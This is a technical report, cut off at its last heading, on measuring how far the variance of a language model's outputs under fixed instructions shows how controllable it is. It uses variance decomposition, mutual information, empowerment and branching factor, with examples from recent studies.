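# Output variance across samples as a measure of how steerable a language model is

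## What is measured when the same prompt is sampled many times

A large language model takes a piece of text, the prompt, and continues it one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities and adds it to the text, which the model then uses to compute the probabilities for the next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible answers to a prompt, and the answer a user sees is one sample from that distribution.

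A language model samples its answers at random, so asking it the same question a hundred times usually produces a range of answers. Measuring the width of that range takes little more than repeated requests and a way to compare texts. Measuring how far a user can control the model is harder, because it requires knowing what the user wanted and testing many different goals. Many people treat the width of the range as a guide to control, but they disagree about whether a narrow or a wide range indicates a controllable model.

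Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, point out that most evaluations run each prompt once and treat the result as the model's behaviour under that prompt. They gave twelve models ten wordings of one creativity task (think of uses for a plastic bottle), a hundred times each. Random differences between answers to the same prompt accounted for about 11% to 34% of the variation in the results, depending on what they scored. Anyone who compares two prompts using a single answer to each therefore cannot tell whether a difference is due to the prompts or to chance.

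### What "fixed instructions" holds constant

To isolate the variation caused by random sampling, an experimenter has to hold the model version, system prompt, user prompt and sampling settings constant.

The model version matters because a provider can replace a model without changing its name. *Advanced Applications of Generative AI in Actuarial Science* (2025), a set of case studies from insurance mathematics, recommends naming an exact version in each request, setting the temperature and random seed where the provider allows it, and storing the configuration with every output.

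A model version also reflects its training, including preference training, which follows the initial training on text and rewards outputs that people or other models rate as better. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as fitting a reward model to human preferences between answers, then adjusting the language model to score well on it, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same goal but fits the language model to the preferences directly.

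The system prompt contains standing instructions that the developer or operator places before the conversation, often where the user can't see them. It might set a persona, a tone or a list of topics to avoid. The user prompt is what the user then types.

Temperature, the best-known sampling setting, adjusts the model's probabilities before the software draws a token. A low temperature makes the most likely tokens even more likely, and a high one gives unlikely tokens a better chance. At zero, the software always takes the most likely token.

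A model often gives different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where every answer should in principle be the same. *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) cites a test by the company Thinking Machines Lab in which a model with 235 billion parameters, run 1,000 times on one prompt at temperature zero, produced 80 different answers. The answers varied because the servers process requests in batches of different sizes, and batch size slightly alters the arithmetic. A tiny numerical difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen, and the texts diverge from there. So even a careful experiment picks up some variation that comes from the servers rather than the model's probabilities.

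### Spread, movement, adherence and steerability

In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) asked several small models to write stories of a given formality, specified as a number between 0 (very informal) and 1 (very formal). A separate neural network scored each story on the same scale. Formality is the *controlled attribute* here, the property that the instruction specifies. The instruction does not specify the plot or the characters' names.

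**Spread** is how much the outputs differ when a user sends the same instruction repeatedly with all settings fixed. If a user asks a hundred times for a story with formality 0.2, some of the stories will score near 0.2 and others further away. The spread in formality is how much those hundred scores vary.

Spread is measured on a particular property, such as wording or formality, and the choice of property can change the conclusion. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent two models prompts such as a request to describe a favourite city in a formal tone, repeated each prompt twenty or thirty times, and counted the distinct answers. For GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, distinct answers made up 24% of the runs at temperature zero and 99% at temperature 0.7. The wording varied widely, but two descriptions of Lisbon can share hardly a sentence and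 still be equally formal. A clearer example comes from the actuarial case studies, in which a model translated the same pieces of computer code ten times. The text of the translations varied, but they all passed the automated tests, which was what the user cared about.

**Movement** is how much the typical output changes when the instruction changes. If stories written to the instruction "0.2" average 0.3 on the scale, and stories written to "0.8" average 0.6, changing the instruction moved the output by 0.3, half the change the user asked for. Estimating the typical output takes many samples at each setting, so a study of movement also has to measure spread.

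**Adherence** is whether a single output does what its instruction asked. Cheng and colleagues allowed a margin of 0.1, so a story that scores 0.27 adheres to a request for 0.2 and one that scores 0.35 does not.

**Steerability** is how reliably a user can get the output to match any of a range of chosen targets by changing the instruction. This definition follows *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025), which describes a steerable model as one that reliably satisfies a wide set of user goals. The paper stresses the width of the set. A test built from everyday requests would include many to make a text more formal and longer, but hardly any to make it more formal and shorter. A model that can only write formally will follow every request for formal prose very well but still be a poor tool for anyone who wants something else.

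The table uses four imaginary models to show how these quantities can differ. Spread is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a story's score from the model's own average.

| Imaginary model | Average score when asked for 0.2 | Average score when asked for 0.8 | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.02 |
| Erratic | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Precise | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.02 |
| Loose | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.15 |

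The stuck model and the precise model have the same spread, so spread alone can't distinguish them, even though the stuck model ignores the instruction and the precise one follows it closely. The erratic and loose models both scatter widely, but the loose one responds to the instruction as strongly as the precise one does. It adheres to the instruction less closely, and if its scores follow a bell curve, about half its stories fall outside a margin of 0.1. A user could still get what they want by asking a few times and keeping the best story. Real models can resemble the stuck one at least in part. When Cheng and colleagues gave no examples in the prompt, all three models they tested on this task leaned towards formal stories.

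How steerable a model appears depends partly on how the range of targets is defined. *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (Vafa, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) separates what a model can produce from what a user can get it to produce. It defines steerability as the second, measured against the best output the model could have produced. Under this definition, a model restricted to one output is perfectly steerable, because the user always gets the best output available. The paper therefore concludes that both quantities have to be measured. If the user instead chooses targets in advance, such as a formality level from 0 to 1, the one-output model misses almost all of them.

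In this report, "steerability" means control by instruction, but the word has a second technical use. In 2023 it was mostly a selling point. Noever and Hyams (2023), in *AI Text-to-Behavior*, quote OpenAI's claim of "enhanced steerability" for its model GPT-4 and remark that the company offered no metric for it. Since then, part of the field has applied the word to *activation steering*, which bypasses instructions and edits the numbers inside the network while it runs. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, add a vector that represents a concept to the model's internal state and ask when the concept then appears in a coherent answer. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) uses a related metric, the slope of a line that relates the strength of the added vector to the change in behaviour. Activation steering requires access to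 the model's internals. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, observe that users often lack that access and have only the prompt.

### Two opposite readings of spread

People who deploy models in regulated or risky settings mostly want low variance. On what one may call the predictability reading, a model is under control if it gives the same answer every time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, take their standard from aviation and nuclear power, where "variance is a liability". Flight software must respond the same way each time, because any single run may go wrong even if the average is good. Khatchadourian and Franco, who work on financial services at IBM, make a similar argument about audits. A bank that uses a model to assess credit must show regulators, possibly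 months later, that identical customers get identical decisions. They therefore counted two outputs as the same only if every character matched. By this measure, two small models (7 and 8 billion parameters) gave identical outputs in all 16 runs at temperature zero, while a 120-billion-parameter model did so in 12.5% of runs. They recommend the small models for all regulated tasks and rate the large one non-compliant.

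There is a good reason for this reading. If outputs repeat, a person who has checked one has in effect checked the next, and a person who has learned which instruction produces which result can rely on it later. But this only helps if the repeated output is the one the person wants. Rabanser and colleagues, for example, run an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) several times on each task and score its consistency as 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that always fails therefore gets full marks, because they want a measure independent of accuracy. They call the overall property reliability and make no claim about steerability, so readers who treat a predictable model as a controlled one are adding that inference themselves. They also concede that taking the same path to every answer may be undesirable in open-ended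 creative work.

Researchers who study creativity, or who want one model to serve people with different values, tend to worry about too little variance. On this flexibility reading, a wide spread shows that the model can still give many kinds of answer, and a narrow one suggests that training has ruled many of them out. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) explain the reason most carefully in *Spectrum Tuning*. Suppose a user wants emails in their own style and supplies a few examples. The model has to start with some probability on many possible styles and then shift that probability towards the one that fits. If training has put nearly all the probability on one style, a few examples may not be enough to shift it. Likewise, if a model has almost stopped writing casual prose, an instruction such as "0.2" for formality has very little probability on casual styles to increase.

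Much of the support for this view comes from complaints about preference training. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes the resulting loss of variety as mode collapse, in which a model's outputs concentrate on a narrow set of answers when many would be valid. The essay *Generative AI mode collapse* mentions models that refuse to write unrhymed poetry, so users who ask for something specific don't get it, in addition to the loss of variety. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) reports the same tendency with system prompts, where a developer describes a persona and the model drifts back to a generic, accommodating assistant. *the compleat cybornaut*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a model's unconstrained creativity as valuable because a human can supervise the model and keep correcting its course.

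Miehling and colleagues also want a model that can represent many groups of people, but they measure how far prompts shift its answers from their starting point, rather than how spread out the answers are. The flexibility reading is about the range of what a model would write across many instructions, whereas spread measures how much its outputs vary under one instruction. If a user asks for stories with formality 0.2 and gets ones anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, the outputs vary widely but the model has shown little flexibility. Sorensen and colleagues list steerability, coverage of the valid answers and matching a target distribution as separate aims. Dierking and colleagues say that a narrow default and a loss of steerability don't imply each other. Their example is an assistant with a narrow default that the user can still steer. It suggests recipes with animal products until it learns that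 the user is vegan, and then switches.

Neither reading is true by definition. Either could still hold for real models in practice, if the training that narrows outputs also makes models better or worse at following instructions. Both could also be partly right, since low spread may be a good sign when the instruction fixes the property being measured and a bad sign when it leaves that property open. Testing the two readings requires comparing spread with direct measurements of control, in the same models and for the same attribute.

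## Spread within one instruction and movement between instructions

Suppose someone collects stories written to many different formality instructions and scores them all. The scores vary because random sampling produces different stories from the same instruction, and because the instructions specify different levels of formality. A single measure of variation across all the scores mixes these two sources.

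People who write prompts for their work already distinguish informally between spread and movement. The practitioners interviewed for *Beyond One Output* (2026) wanted to know how varied the answers to one input are, and whether the differences they saw after editing a prompt were meaningful or just noise. One of them had recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts by hand in ChatGPT hundreds of times. The distinction also has an exact mathematical form, which shows what we can learn about control from spread.

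### Splitting the variance

Call the instruction U and the score of the output Y. The variance of Y is the average squared distance between a score and the overall average. The law of total variance splits it into two parts:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y|U)] + Var(E[Y|U])

Here E[ ] means "the average of" and the vertical bar means "given". Var(Y|U) is the variance among outputs that share an instruction, and its average over all the instructions, E[Var(Y|U)], is the spread in squared units. E[Y|U] is the average score under one instruction. Var(E[Y|U]) measures how far apart those averages are, and is the movement, also in squared units.

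The split works because a story's difference from the overall average equals its difference from its own instruction's average plus that average's difference from the overall one. Squaring this sum gives the two squares plus a cross term. The cross term averages to zero because the differences from an instruction's own average cancel out within that instruction.

The loose model in the previous section's table of imaginary models has a spread of 0.15, so its within-instruction variance is 0.15 squared, or 0.0225. Its averages are 0.2 and 0.8, each 0.3 from the midpoint, so its between-instruction variance is 0.09. Instructions account for 80% of the total variance in the loose model and 99.6% in the precise model. They account for none of it in the stuck and erratic models, although the erratic model's total variance is more than 150 times the stuck model's.

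The percentage depends on which instructions go into the test. If users only ask for 0.4 and 0.6, and the loose model hits both on average, the between-instruction variance drops to 0.01 and the percentage drops from 80% to 31%, even though the model is no worse. Percentages from two studies are comparable only if the studies' instructions cover a similar range.

The instructions also have to ask for different things. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) asks each model the same question with ten random seeds to measure sampling noise, then in thirty wordings at temperature zero to measure sensitivity to phrasing. It treats both as nuisances, because rephrasing a question isn't supposed to change the answer. A model whose output shifts with every paraphrase would have a large between-instruction variance but give its user less control. When refusals leave fewer than two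 valid answers, the study records the sampling noise as undefined instead of zero, so that refusal isn't mistaken for perfect stability.

### The same split in bits

Variance only works for attributes that have a meaningful average, which genre and language don't. The variance between instructions also doesn't capture every way a model can respond to an instruction. Suppose one instruction asks for stories of medium formality and another asks for stories that are either very formal or very casual, at random. If the model follows both perfectly, both sets of stories have an average formality of 0.5, so the variance between instructions is zero.

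Entropy avoids both problems. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, describe it as the uncertainty about an outcome before anyone observes it. The formula is H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), where p(y) is the probability of the value y. An outcome that is certain has an entropy of zero, and four equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 2 bits. H(Y|U) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, for someone who knows the instruction. That is spread again, now in bits. Subtracting it from the total leaves the *mutual information* between instruction and output:

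I(U;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|U)

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing the instruction reduces uncertainty about the output. It is symmetric, so it also measures how much a reader can learn about the instruction from the output. It is highest when a reader could identify the instruction behind every story in the pile. Unlike movement, which measures only a change in the average, mutual information measures any change in the mix of outputs.

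### Five models and four seasons

In this example, users send a model one of four instructions, each equally often: write a story set in spring, summer, autumn or winter. Y is the season in which the story takes place. Five hypothetical models respond as follows.

- The constant model always writes about winter.
- The random model picks a season by chance, whatever the instruction.
- The obedient model always writes about the season requested.
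- The shifted model always writes about the following season, so a request for spring produces summer.
- The mostly obedient model writes about the requested season 80% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other three by chance.

| Imaginary model | Spread, in bits | Total entropy, in bits | Mutual information, in bits | Adherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| Random | 2 | 2 | 0 | 25% |
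| Obedient | 0 | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| Shifted | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0% |
| Mostly obedient | 1.04 | 2 | 0.96 | 80% |

The constant and obedient models both have zero spread, but only the obedient one can be steered. This repeats the contrast between the stuck and precise models. Real models sometimes come close to the constant one. When Cheng and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, for text with a longer average word length, it tended to produce stock sentences such as the one about the quick brown fox.

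The mostly obedient model gives the right season with probability 0.8 and each of the others with probability about 0.067, so its spread is 0.8 × 0.32 + 3 × 0.067 × 3.91 ≈ 1.04 bits. It follows four instructions out of five, but its outputs carry less than half as much information about the instruction as the obedient model's do, because its errors are unpredictable. If it always gave the following season when it erred, adherence would still be 80%, but spread would fall to 0.72 bits and mutual information would rise to 1.28 bits.

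The shifted model never follows its instructions, but it has the highest possible mutual information and counts as controllable in control theory. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, treat a controller as a communication channel that carries a choice of input to a resulting state. They prove that a system is perfectly controllable from a given starting state when every outcome is reachable and no uncertainty about the outcome remains once the input is known. The constant model fails the first condition, and the random model fails the second. The shifted model meets both, because an engineer who knows how it behaves can reliably get winter by asking for autumn.

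But someone who types "winter" expects the word to have its ordinary meaning, so the shifted model is useless to them. Mutual information shows that outputs depend on instructions, but measuring adherence requires comparing each output with what the user requested. Measures of distance from a target, covered in a later section, make that comparison.

The certainty condition matters as much as reachability. *Taming AI Bots* (2023) points out that a well-trained model can produce any meaningful sentence with some non-zero probability, and calls a model "controllable" only if it can reach a chosen meaning almost surely. The random model regularly produces every season, which would be useful if the aim were coverage, but its user has no influence over which season comes next.

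### How spread limits control

Although low spread is ambiguous, high spread in the controlled attribute isn't. If the attribute has K possible values, its total entropy is highest when all K are equally common, and is then log₂ K. Mutual information is the total entropy minus the spread, so

I(U;Y) ≤ log₂ K − H(Y|U)

With four seasons, log₂ K is 2 bits, so a model with a spread of 1.5 bits can have at most half a bit of mutual information between instruction and output. Low spread does not guarantee high mutual information, which at zero spread can be anything from 0 bits (the constant model) to 2 bits (the obedient model).

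Spread also limits how high adherence can be. For a given rate of adherence, spread is greatest when the errors fall evenly on all the wrong values, as they do in the mostly obedient model. A model with 80% adherence can therefore have at most 1.04 bits of spread on this task, and anyone who measures more than that can rule out 80% adherence without reading the stories. A spread of 1.5 bits rules out adherence above about 65%.

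This supports the predictability reading in only one direction. If the property a user is trying to set varies widely, the user can't control it tightly.

Touchette and Lloyd call the uncertainty that remains after the choice of input the *control loss*, and they prove that it can't exceed the entropy of the noise acting on the system. In a language model, most of that noise comes from drawing tokens at random. Switching off the sampling brings the loss close to zero for any model, including one that gives the same output for every instruction, so a user can always reduce the spread this way without gaining any ability to choose the outcome.

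One way to measure control over a continuous attribute, such as formality, is to round its values into intervals and define control to a given accuracy. Small fluctuations then count as spread only if the intervals are narrow, so the width should match the margin of error that the user can tolerate.

The ceiling applies only to the controlled attribute. Let T be the full text of a story. Since the text determines the season, the spread of the text splits in two:

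H(T|U) = H(Y|U) + H(T|Y,U)

The left side is the variation in text under one instruction. The right side has the variation in season and the variation in everything else among stories set in the same season. If the obedient model had a thousand equally likely stories for each season, its texts would have a spread of about 10 bits per instruction, all of it in plot, characters and wording. Its spread in season would still be zero, and its mutual information with the instruction would still be 2 bits. Measured over the whole text, it would be far more variable than the constant model with a single winter story, but the extra variation would be in things the user had left open.

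The flexibility reading is partly right here. Variety in the attributes an instruction leaves open doesn't reduce the user's control, and in creative work it may be exactly what the user wants. But that variety doesn't show that the user could set those attributes. A model that produces many different plots when the instruction doesn't specify one might still ignore a request for a particular plot. Checking this requires a second test, with instructions that specify the plot.

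### Channel capacity and empowerment

Mutual information depends on how often users send each instruction. If everyone asked for winter, the obedient model would write only winter stories, so its total entropy would be zero and it would be indistinguishable from the constant model. *Channel capacity*, the highest mutual information that any mix of instructions could produce for a fixed model, removes this dependence.

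A model might follow requests for spring and summer but answer a request for either autumn or winter by choosing between those two at random, with equal probability. If all four instructions are equally common, the mutual information is 1.5 bits. It rises to the capacity, log₂ 3 or about 1.58 bits, if a third of requests are for spring, a third for summer and a third for either of the others. This capacity is equivalent to three options that the user can select without error, which here are spring, summer, and an unspecified one of autumn and winter.

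Salge and colleagues define the *empowerment* of an agent, such as a robot or an animal, as the capacity of the channel from its actions to what its sensors later register. Empowerment measures what the agent could bring about, whether or not it does. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, explains it as a combination of the variety of outcomes an agent can achieve and its control over which one occurs. In the formula, H(Y) measures the variety, and H(Y|U), which is subtracted from it, measures the loss of control, so a wide range of outcomes doesn't add to empowerment if the agent can't choose between them.

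If the user is the agent and the instruction is the action, the user's empowerment over the four seasons is 2 bits with the obedient model and zero with the constant and random ones. Salge and colleagues mention the psychologist Martin Seligman's work on learned helplessness, which concerns situations where a person's actions seem to have random effects or none, as they would for users of the random and constant models. Capacity is a generous measure of steerability because it assumes that the user knows how the model responds to every instruction, so the shifted model gets the maximum score.

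Most research applying empowerment to language models measures the model's influence over its environment rather than the user's influence over the model. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026), for example, measures how much an agent's actions influence an environment such as a website or a puzzle. It averages over the actions the agent takes, whereas the original definition of empowerment takes a maximum, and finds that the result correlates strongly with agents' task performance. An agent that is good at changing websites could still be bad at following instructions, so these results don't show how much control the user has.

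Their work exposes a difficulty with any such measure on text. The obvious way to estimate mutual information is to count how often each outcome occurs, but counting treats two phrasings of the same grid position as different outcomes. When Song and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, counting produced much larger errors. Their alternative, which converts each text into numbers that represent its meaning, stayed close to its original accuracy.

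### Mutual information as a guide to performance

The formula suggests that a good prompt should produce varied answers overall but little uncertainty about each one. *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels* (Sorensen, Robinson and colleagues, 2022) tested this on classification and short-answer tasks, using twenty templates for each of eight datasets. A template is the fixed wording around an input such as a film review. Here the input varies, so U stands for the review and Y for the model's answer.

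For each template, they recorded the probabilities that the model gave to each possible answer on 500 inputs per dataset. They computed the entropy of the average of those 500 distributions, subtracted the average of their 500 entropies, and chose the template with the largest difference. The method doesn't require knowing the correct answers. A template scores low if it makes the model call every review positive, because the averaged distribution then has low entropy, or if it leaves the model unsure about each review, because the individual entropies are then high.

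On the largest model tested, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, the chosen template closed 90% of the gap between the average template's accuracy and the best one's. It was the best of the twenty on three of the eight datasets and beat the average on all eight. The method did poorly on two datasets where hardly any template beat chance, so there was little for it to find. It would also fail on a template that made the model consistently swap "positive" and "negative", the equivalent of the shifted model. The good results suggest that such swaps were rare in these tasks.

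A follow-up shows what happens when only one part of the formula guides the choice. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Probability-based Prompt Selection Through Unified Evaluation and Analysis*, compared several published selection methods on thirteen datasets with a hundred prompts each, and found that most of them roughly correspond to pieces of the mutual information. Their results were as follows:

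- Choosing the prompt with the highest average uncertainty per input, which means the greatest spread, did no better than the average prompt.
- Choosing the prompt with the least uncertainty for each input did well, and on balanced datasets it beat the original mutual-information method.
- Choosing for variety of answers across inputs was the best existing method on average, reaching 88% of the score of the best available prompt.
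- A combination of low uncertainty and variety reached 95%.

So low spread was useful evidence in practice, even though a constant model also has low spread. Yang and colleagues warn that this evidence should fail when a model can't do the task and very confidently gives the same answer to every input. They had also left out datasets in which one answer was much more common than the others, where a model that always gave that answer could have scored well by luck. No method was best on every dataset.

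The closest test against steerability itself comes from robotics. *ReSteer* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested models that control a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction, changing the instruction partway through a task and recording whether the robot completed the new one. Three models that succeeded on more than 90% of single tasks had average success rates of only 25% to 40% after a switch. A robot already moving to close the oven would often close it despite the new instruction. This happened because each training demonstration showed a single task from start to finish, so the arm's position was usually enough to identify the task and the model could learn to ignore the instruction.

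Chen and colleagues then estimated the mutual information between instruction and action at a given moment, which is the entropy of the robot's actions across all instructions minus the average entropy under each one. They prove that a model needs some minimum amount of mutual information to switch tasks, because different tasks require different actions. The correlation between mutual information and measured steerability was 0.74 across model types and training methods, and more than 0.9 within one family of models. Although the experiment used a robot arm rather than a chatbot, it shows that a model can be competent under a fixed instruction but respond little to a new one.

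*Steerable by Design* (2026) uses the same difference as a training goal for text models. It splices texts together so that the next passage is hard to predict from the context alone, and supplies a steering signal that makes the passage predictable again. A model that ignores the signal predicts worse, and this penalty, summed over the passage, is exactly the mutual information between signal and text. The method rewards responsiveness directly, whereas a model trained only for low entropy could succeed by always continuing in the same way.

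### Twelve models, ten prompts

Haase and colleagues measured the variance split directly in their plastic-bottle experiment, which they ran in December 2025 on ordinary language models at each provider's default settings. One of the ten prompts was a plain baseline. Five tried a strategy: an example, an instruction to think across domains, a warning against generic ideas, a request to reason step by step, and a persona ("You are the most creative person on the planet"). The other four changed only the phrasing, the format, the order of information or the spelling.

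An automatic scorer rated the originality of every idea from 1 to 5, and each answer's score was the average over its ideas. The researchers also counted the ideas. They fitted a statistical model in which each result is the sum of an overall average, an effect of the language model, an effect of the prompt, an effect of the combination of the two, and a random remainder for each run.

| Source of variation | Originality | Number of ideas |
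|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 36.43% | 4.22% |
| Language model | 40.94% | 51.25% |
| Combination of model and prompt | 12.07% | about 10.8% |
| Repeated sampling | 10.56% | 33.70% |

Changing the prompt thus changed originality far more than resampling did, while the number of ideas varied greatly from run to run and hardly depended on the prompt. Users may still be able to control the number of ideas. None of the prompts specified it, so it was a free attribute, and requesting ten ideas might have fixed it almost completely. When the format prompt banned colons, 99.99% of the resulting ideas contained none, which suggests that a direct request can have a strong effect. That prompt also had an unrequested effect, lowering the share of unique ideas to 5.9 percentage points below the baseline.

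The pooled percentages also hide large differences between models. The split for a single model can be calculated from its published averages and standard deviations, using the law of total variance. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompts account for about 70% of the variance in the number of ideas, with an average of 76 ideas for the step-by-step prompt and 15 for the persona. That effect barely shows in the pooled figures because the models differ so much from each other, with some listing 11 ideas and others more than 150.

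The same calculation for originality lets us compare spread and movement directly. Both score columns below are standard deviations on the five-point scale.

| Model | Spread within a prompt | Variation between prompt averages | Prompts' share of the model's variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 91% |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 91% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.08 | 0.09 | 56% |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.12 | 0.10 | 39% |

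Grok and Llama have similar spreads, but Grok's averages vary more than three times as much between prompts. The persona prompt raised Grok's average from 3.52 to 4.39 and Llama's only from 3.39 to 3.51. Across all twelve models, the correlation between spread and variation between prompts is about −0.2, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with so few models. This gives little support to either the predictability reading or the flexibility reading. Gemma 3 27B fits the flexibility reading poorly, since it repeated specific phrases in 64% of its outputs, yet the persona prompt raised its originality by more than most models', from 3.30 to 3.84.

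Two features of the design limit what this comparison can show. First, an answer's score is an average over its ideas, and averages over more ideas fluctuate less. GPT 5.2 listed about 158 ideas per answer and Mistral Nemo 11, which probably accounts for some of the difference in their spreads. Grok and Llama listed 23 and 21, so comparing those two is safer. This also affects the paper's observation that the persona made outputs both more original and less predictable, since answers to that prompt were much shorter. Second, no prompt asked for *unoriginal* ideas or for a set level of originality. The experiment measured movement, mostly towards more originality, but did not test whether a user could get a chosen level.

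Haase and colleagues suggest that a user who dislikes an answer might run the same prompt again. This is more likely to work when the spread is large relative to the change the user wants. Claude Sonnet 4.5's originality score averaged 3.50 with the baseline prompt, with a standard deviation of 0.06, and 4.26 with the persona. That gap is more than twelve standard deviations, so rerunning the baseline would practically never produce an answer as original as the persona's average. For Llama the gap is less than two standard deviations, so a handful of extra runs could produce an answer that matches the better prompt's average.

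## Token entropy and the branching factor

Entropy was easy to calculate for the four seasons because there were only four outcomes to list. There are far too many possible stories of a few hundred tokens to list, so researchers measure the entropy of a full text under one instruction, H(T|U) in the previous section, using the probabilities that the model computes for the next token at each step.

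### From one token to a whole output

*Token entropy* is the entropy of the model's next-token distribution at a single step. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.5 and two others 0.25 each, the token entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits.

The chain rule for entropy adds these steps together. If T₁, T₂ and so on are the tokens of the text, then

H(T|U) = H(T₁|U) + H(T₂|T₁,U) + H(T₃|T₁,T₂,U) + …

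Each term is the token entropy at that position, averaged over the possible preceding texts. Suppose a model writes two-word openings that start with "Once" or "The" with equal probability. After "Once" it always writes "upon", and after "The" it writes one of four equally likely nouns. The first step has 1 bit of entropy. The second has 0 bits half the time and 2 bits the other half, which averages to 1 bit. The total is 2 bits, the same as the formula gives for the five possible openings.

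A long text has too many possible beginnings to average over all of them, but samples give an estimate. The token entropies along "Once upon" add up to 1 bit, and those along "The fox" add up to 3 bits. Over many samples, the average approaches the correct total of 2 bits.

The total entropy of a response grows with its length. A model that writes 500-token stories at 1 bit per token has 500 bits of entropy, and one that writes 10-token headlines at 3 bits per token has 30. The headline model has a lower total even though it has more options at each step. *Do LLMs estimate uncertainty well in instruction-following?* (Heo, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) found a similar length bias in the total probability of an answer, which tends to fall as tokens are added. Dividing the total entropy by the number of tokens removes this effect and gives the average entropy per token.

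### The branching factor and its estimator

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, convert the average entropy per token into a number of options, called the *branching factor*. They treat the possible outputs as a tree that splits at every token. The branching factor is the number of equally likely branches a regular tree would need at each step to have the same total entropy. It equals 2 raised to the average entropy per token in bits. The two-word model has 1 bit per token, so its branching factor is 2.

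They estimate it as follows:

1. Sample 50 outputs for a prompt at temperature 1.0. At each step, keep only the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability, and rescale their probabilities to add up to 1.
2. For a short output, compute the token entropy at every step and average over the output's length. For a long one, average −log₂ of the probability of each token drawn, a quantity known as its surprise.
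3. Average the results over the 50 outputs and raise 2 to that power.
4. Average over all the prompts in the task.

Four samples from the two-word model might be "Once upon" three times and "The fox" once. The negative log probability per token averages 0.5 bits for each "Once upon" and 1.5 bits for "The fox". The mean over the four samples is 0.75 bits, so the estimated branching factor is 2 to the power 0.75, or about 1.68. If each phrase had appeared twice, the estimate would have been exactly 2.

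Step 2 uses surprise for long outputs because it needs one probability per step instead of the whole list. Surprise equals token entropy on average, and the random differences between them tend to cancel out over a long text. Yang and colleagues recommend switching to surprise somewhere between 20 and 50 tokens. They also warn that small samples miss rare branches, so the estimates are lower bounds. Model families divide text into tokens differently, so raw branching factors are comparable only within a family.

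### Base and aligned Llama models

The study compared base models from the Llama-2 and Llama-3 families with their "aligned" versions, which had gone through supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and preference training. The five tasks were exam questions, writing on a topic while avoiding banned words, news articles, stories, and continuing a string of random tokens.

Overall, the base models' branching factors were about two to five times as high as the aligned models'. The gap was largest at the start of the output, where the factor could be about 12 in a base model and about 1.2 in an aligned one, or about 3.6 and 0.26 bits per token.

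The branching factor also tended to fall as an output went on, in both base and aligned models, even with random strings, where no meaning could guide the continuation. To find out why, the researchers replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of an output with random tokens the model had not written. The branching factor jumped and then declined again. They conclude that models generally narrow their options as they continue their own text, and that alignment lowers the branching factor overall and makes its early fall steeper. Even after dividing by length, a long answer can therefore have a lower branching factor than a short one just because more of its tokens come late in the output.

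This complicates comparisons with chain-of-thought models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, so Yang and colleagues cut outputs to the same length. Two reasoning models, which DeepSeek trained on top of Llama, had lower branching factors than the ordinary aligned models at every length, including the earliest positions, and their results varied less between samples. The table shows this for science and mathematics questions at a temperature of 0.6, which lowers all the branching factors.

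| Model | Branching factor | Standard deviation of score, one answer per question |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 1.23 | 14.3 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct (aligned) | 1.28 | 16.4 |
| Llama-3-70B (base) | 1.31 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 1.23 | 27.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (aligned) | 1.31 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 1.35 | 36.4 |

Among models of the same size, a lower branching factor went with more stable scores, and the study calls branching factor a strong predictor of stability. But the two DeepSeek models have the same branching factor, and the smaller one's scores varied nearly twice as much, so branching factor is only a rough guide even to how much scores vary.

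More informative prompts did not consistently narrow the output when the researchers varied the number of worked examples, the number of banned words, and the length of the story plot or news text they supplied. More news text generally lowered the branching factor, but more banned words could raise it. The researchers suggest that negated instructions are harder to process, and that unexpected content in general widens a model's options. In a separate test, the branching factor was higher after a message that part of a plan had failed than after a message that all was going well. A rise in entropy after a user adds a constraint is therefore not evidence that the model ignored it. The banned-words task could have shown how entropy relates to adherence, but the study reports only the branching factor for it.

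### Why a low branching factor is weak evidence of control

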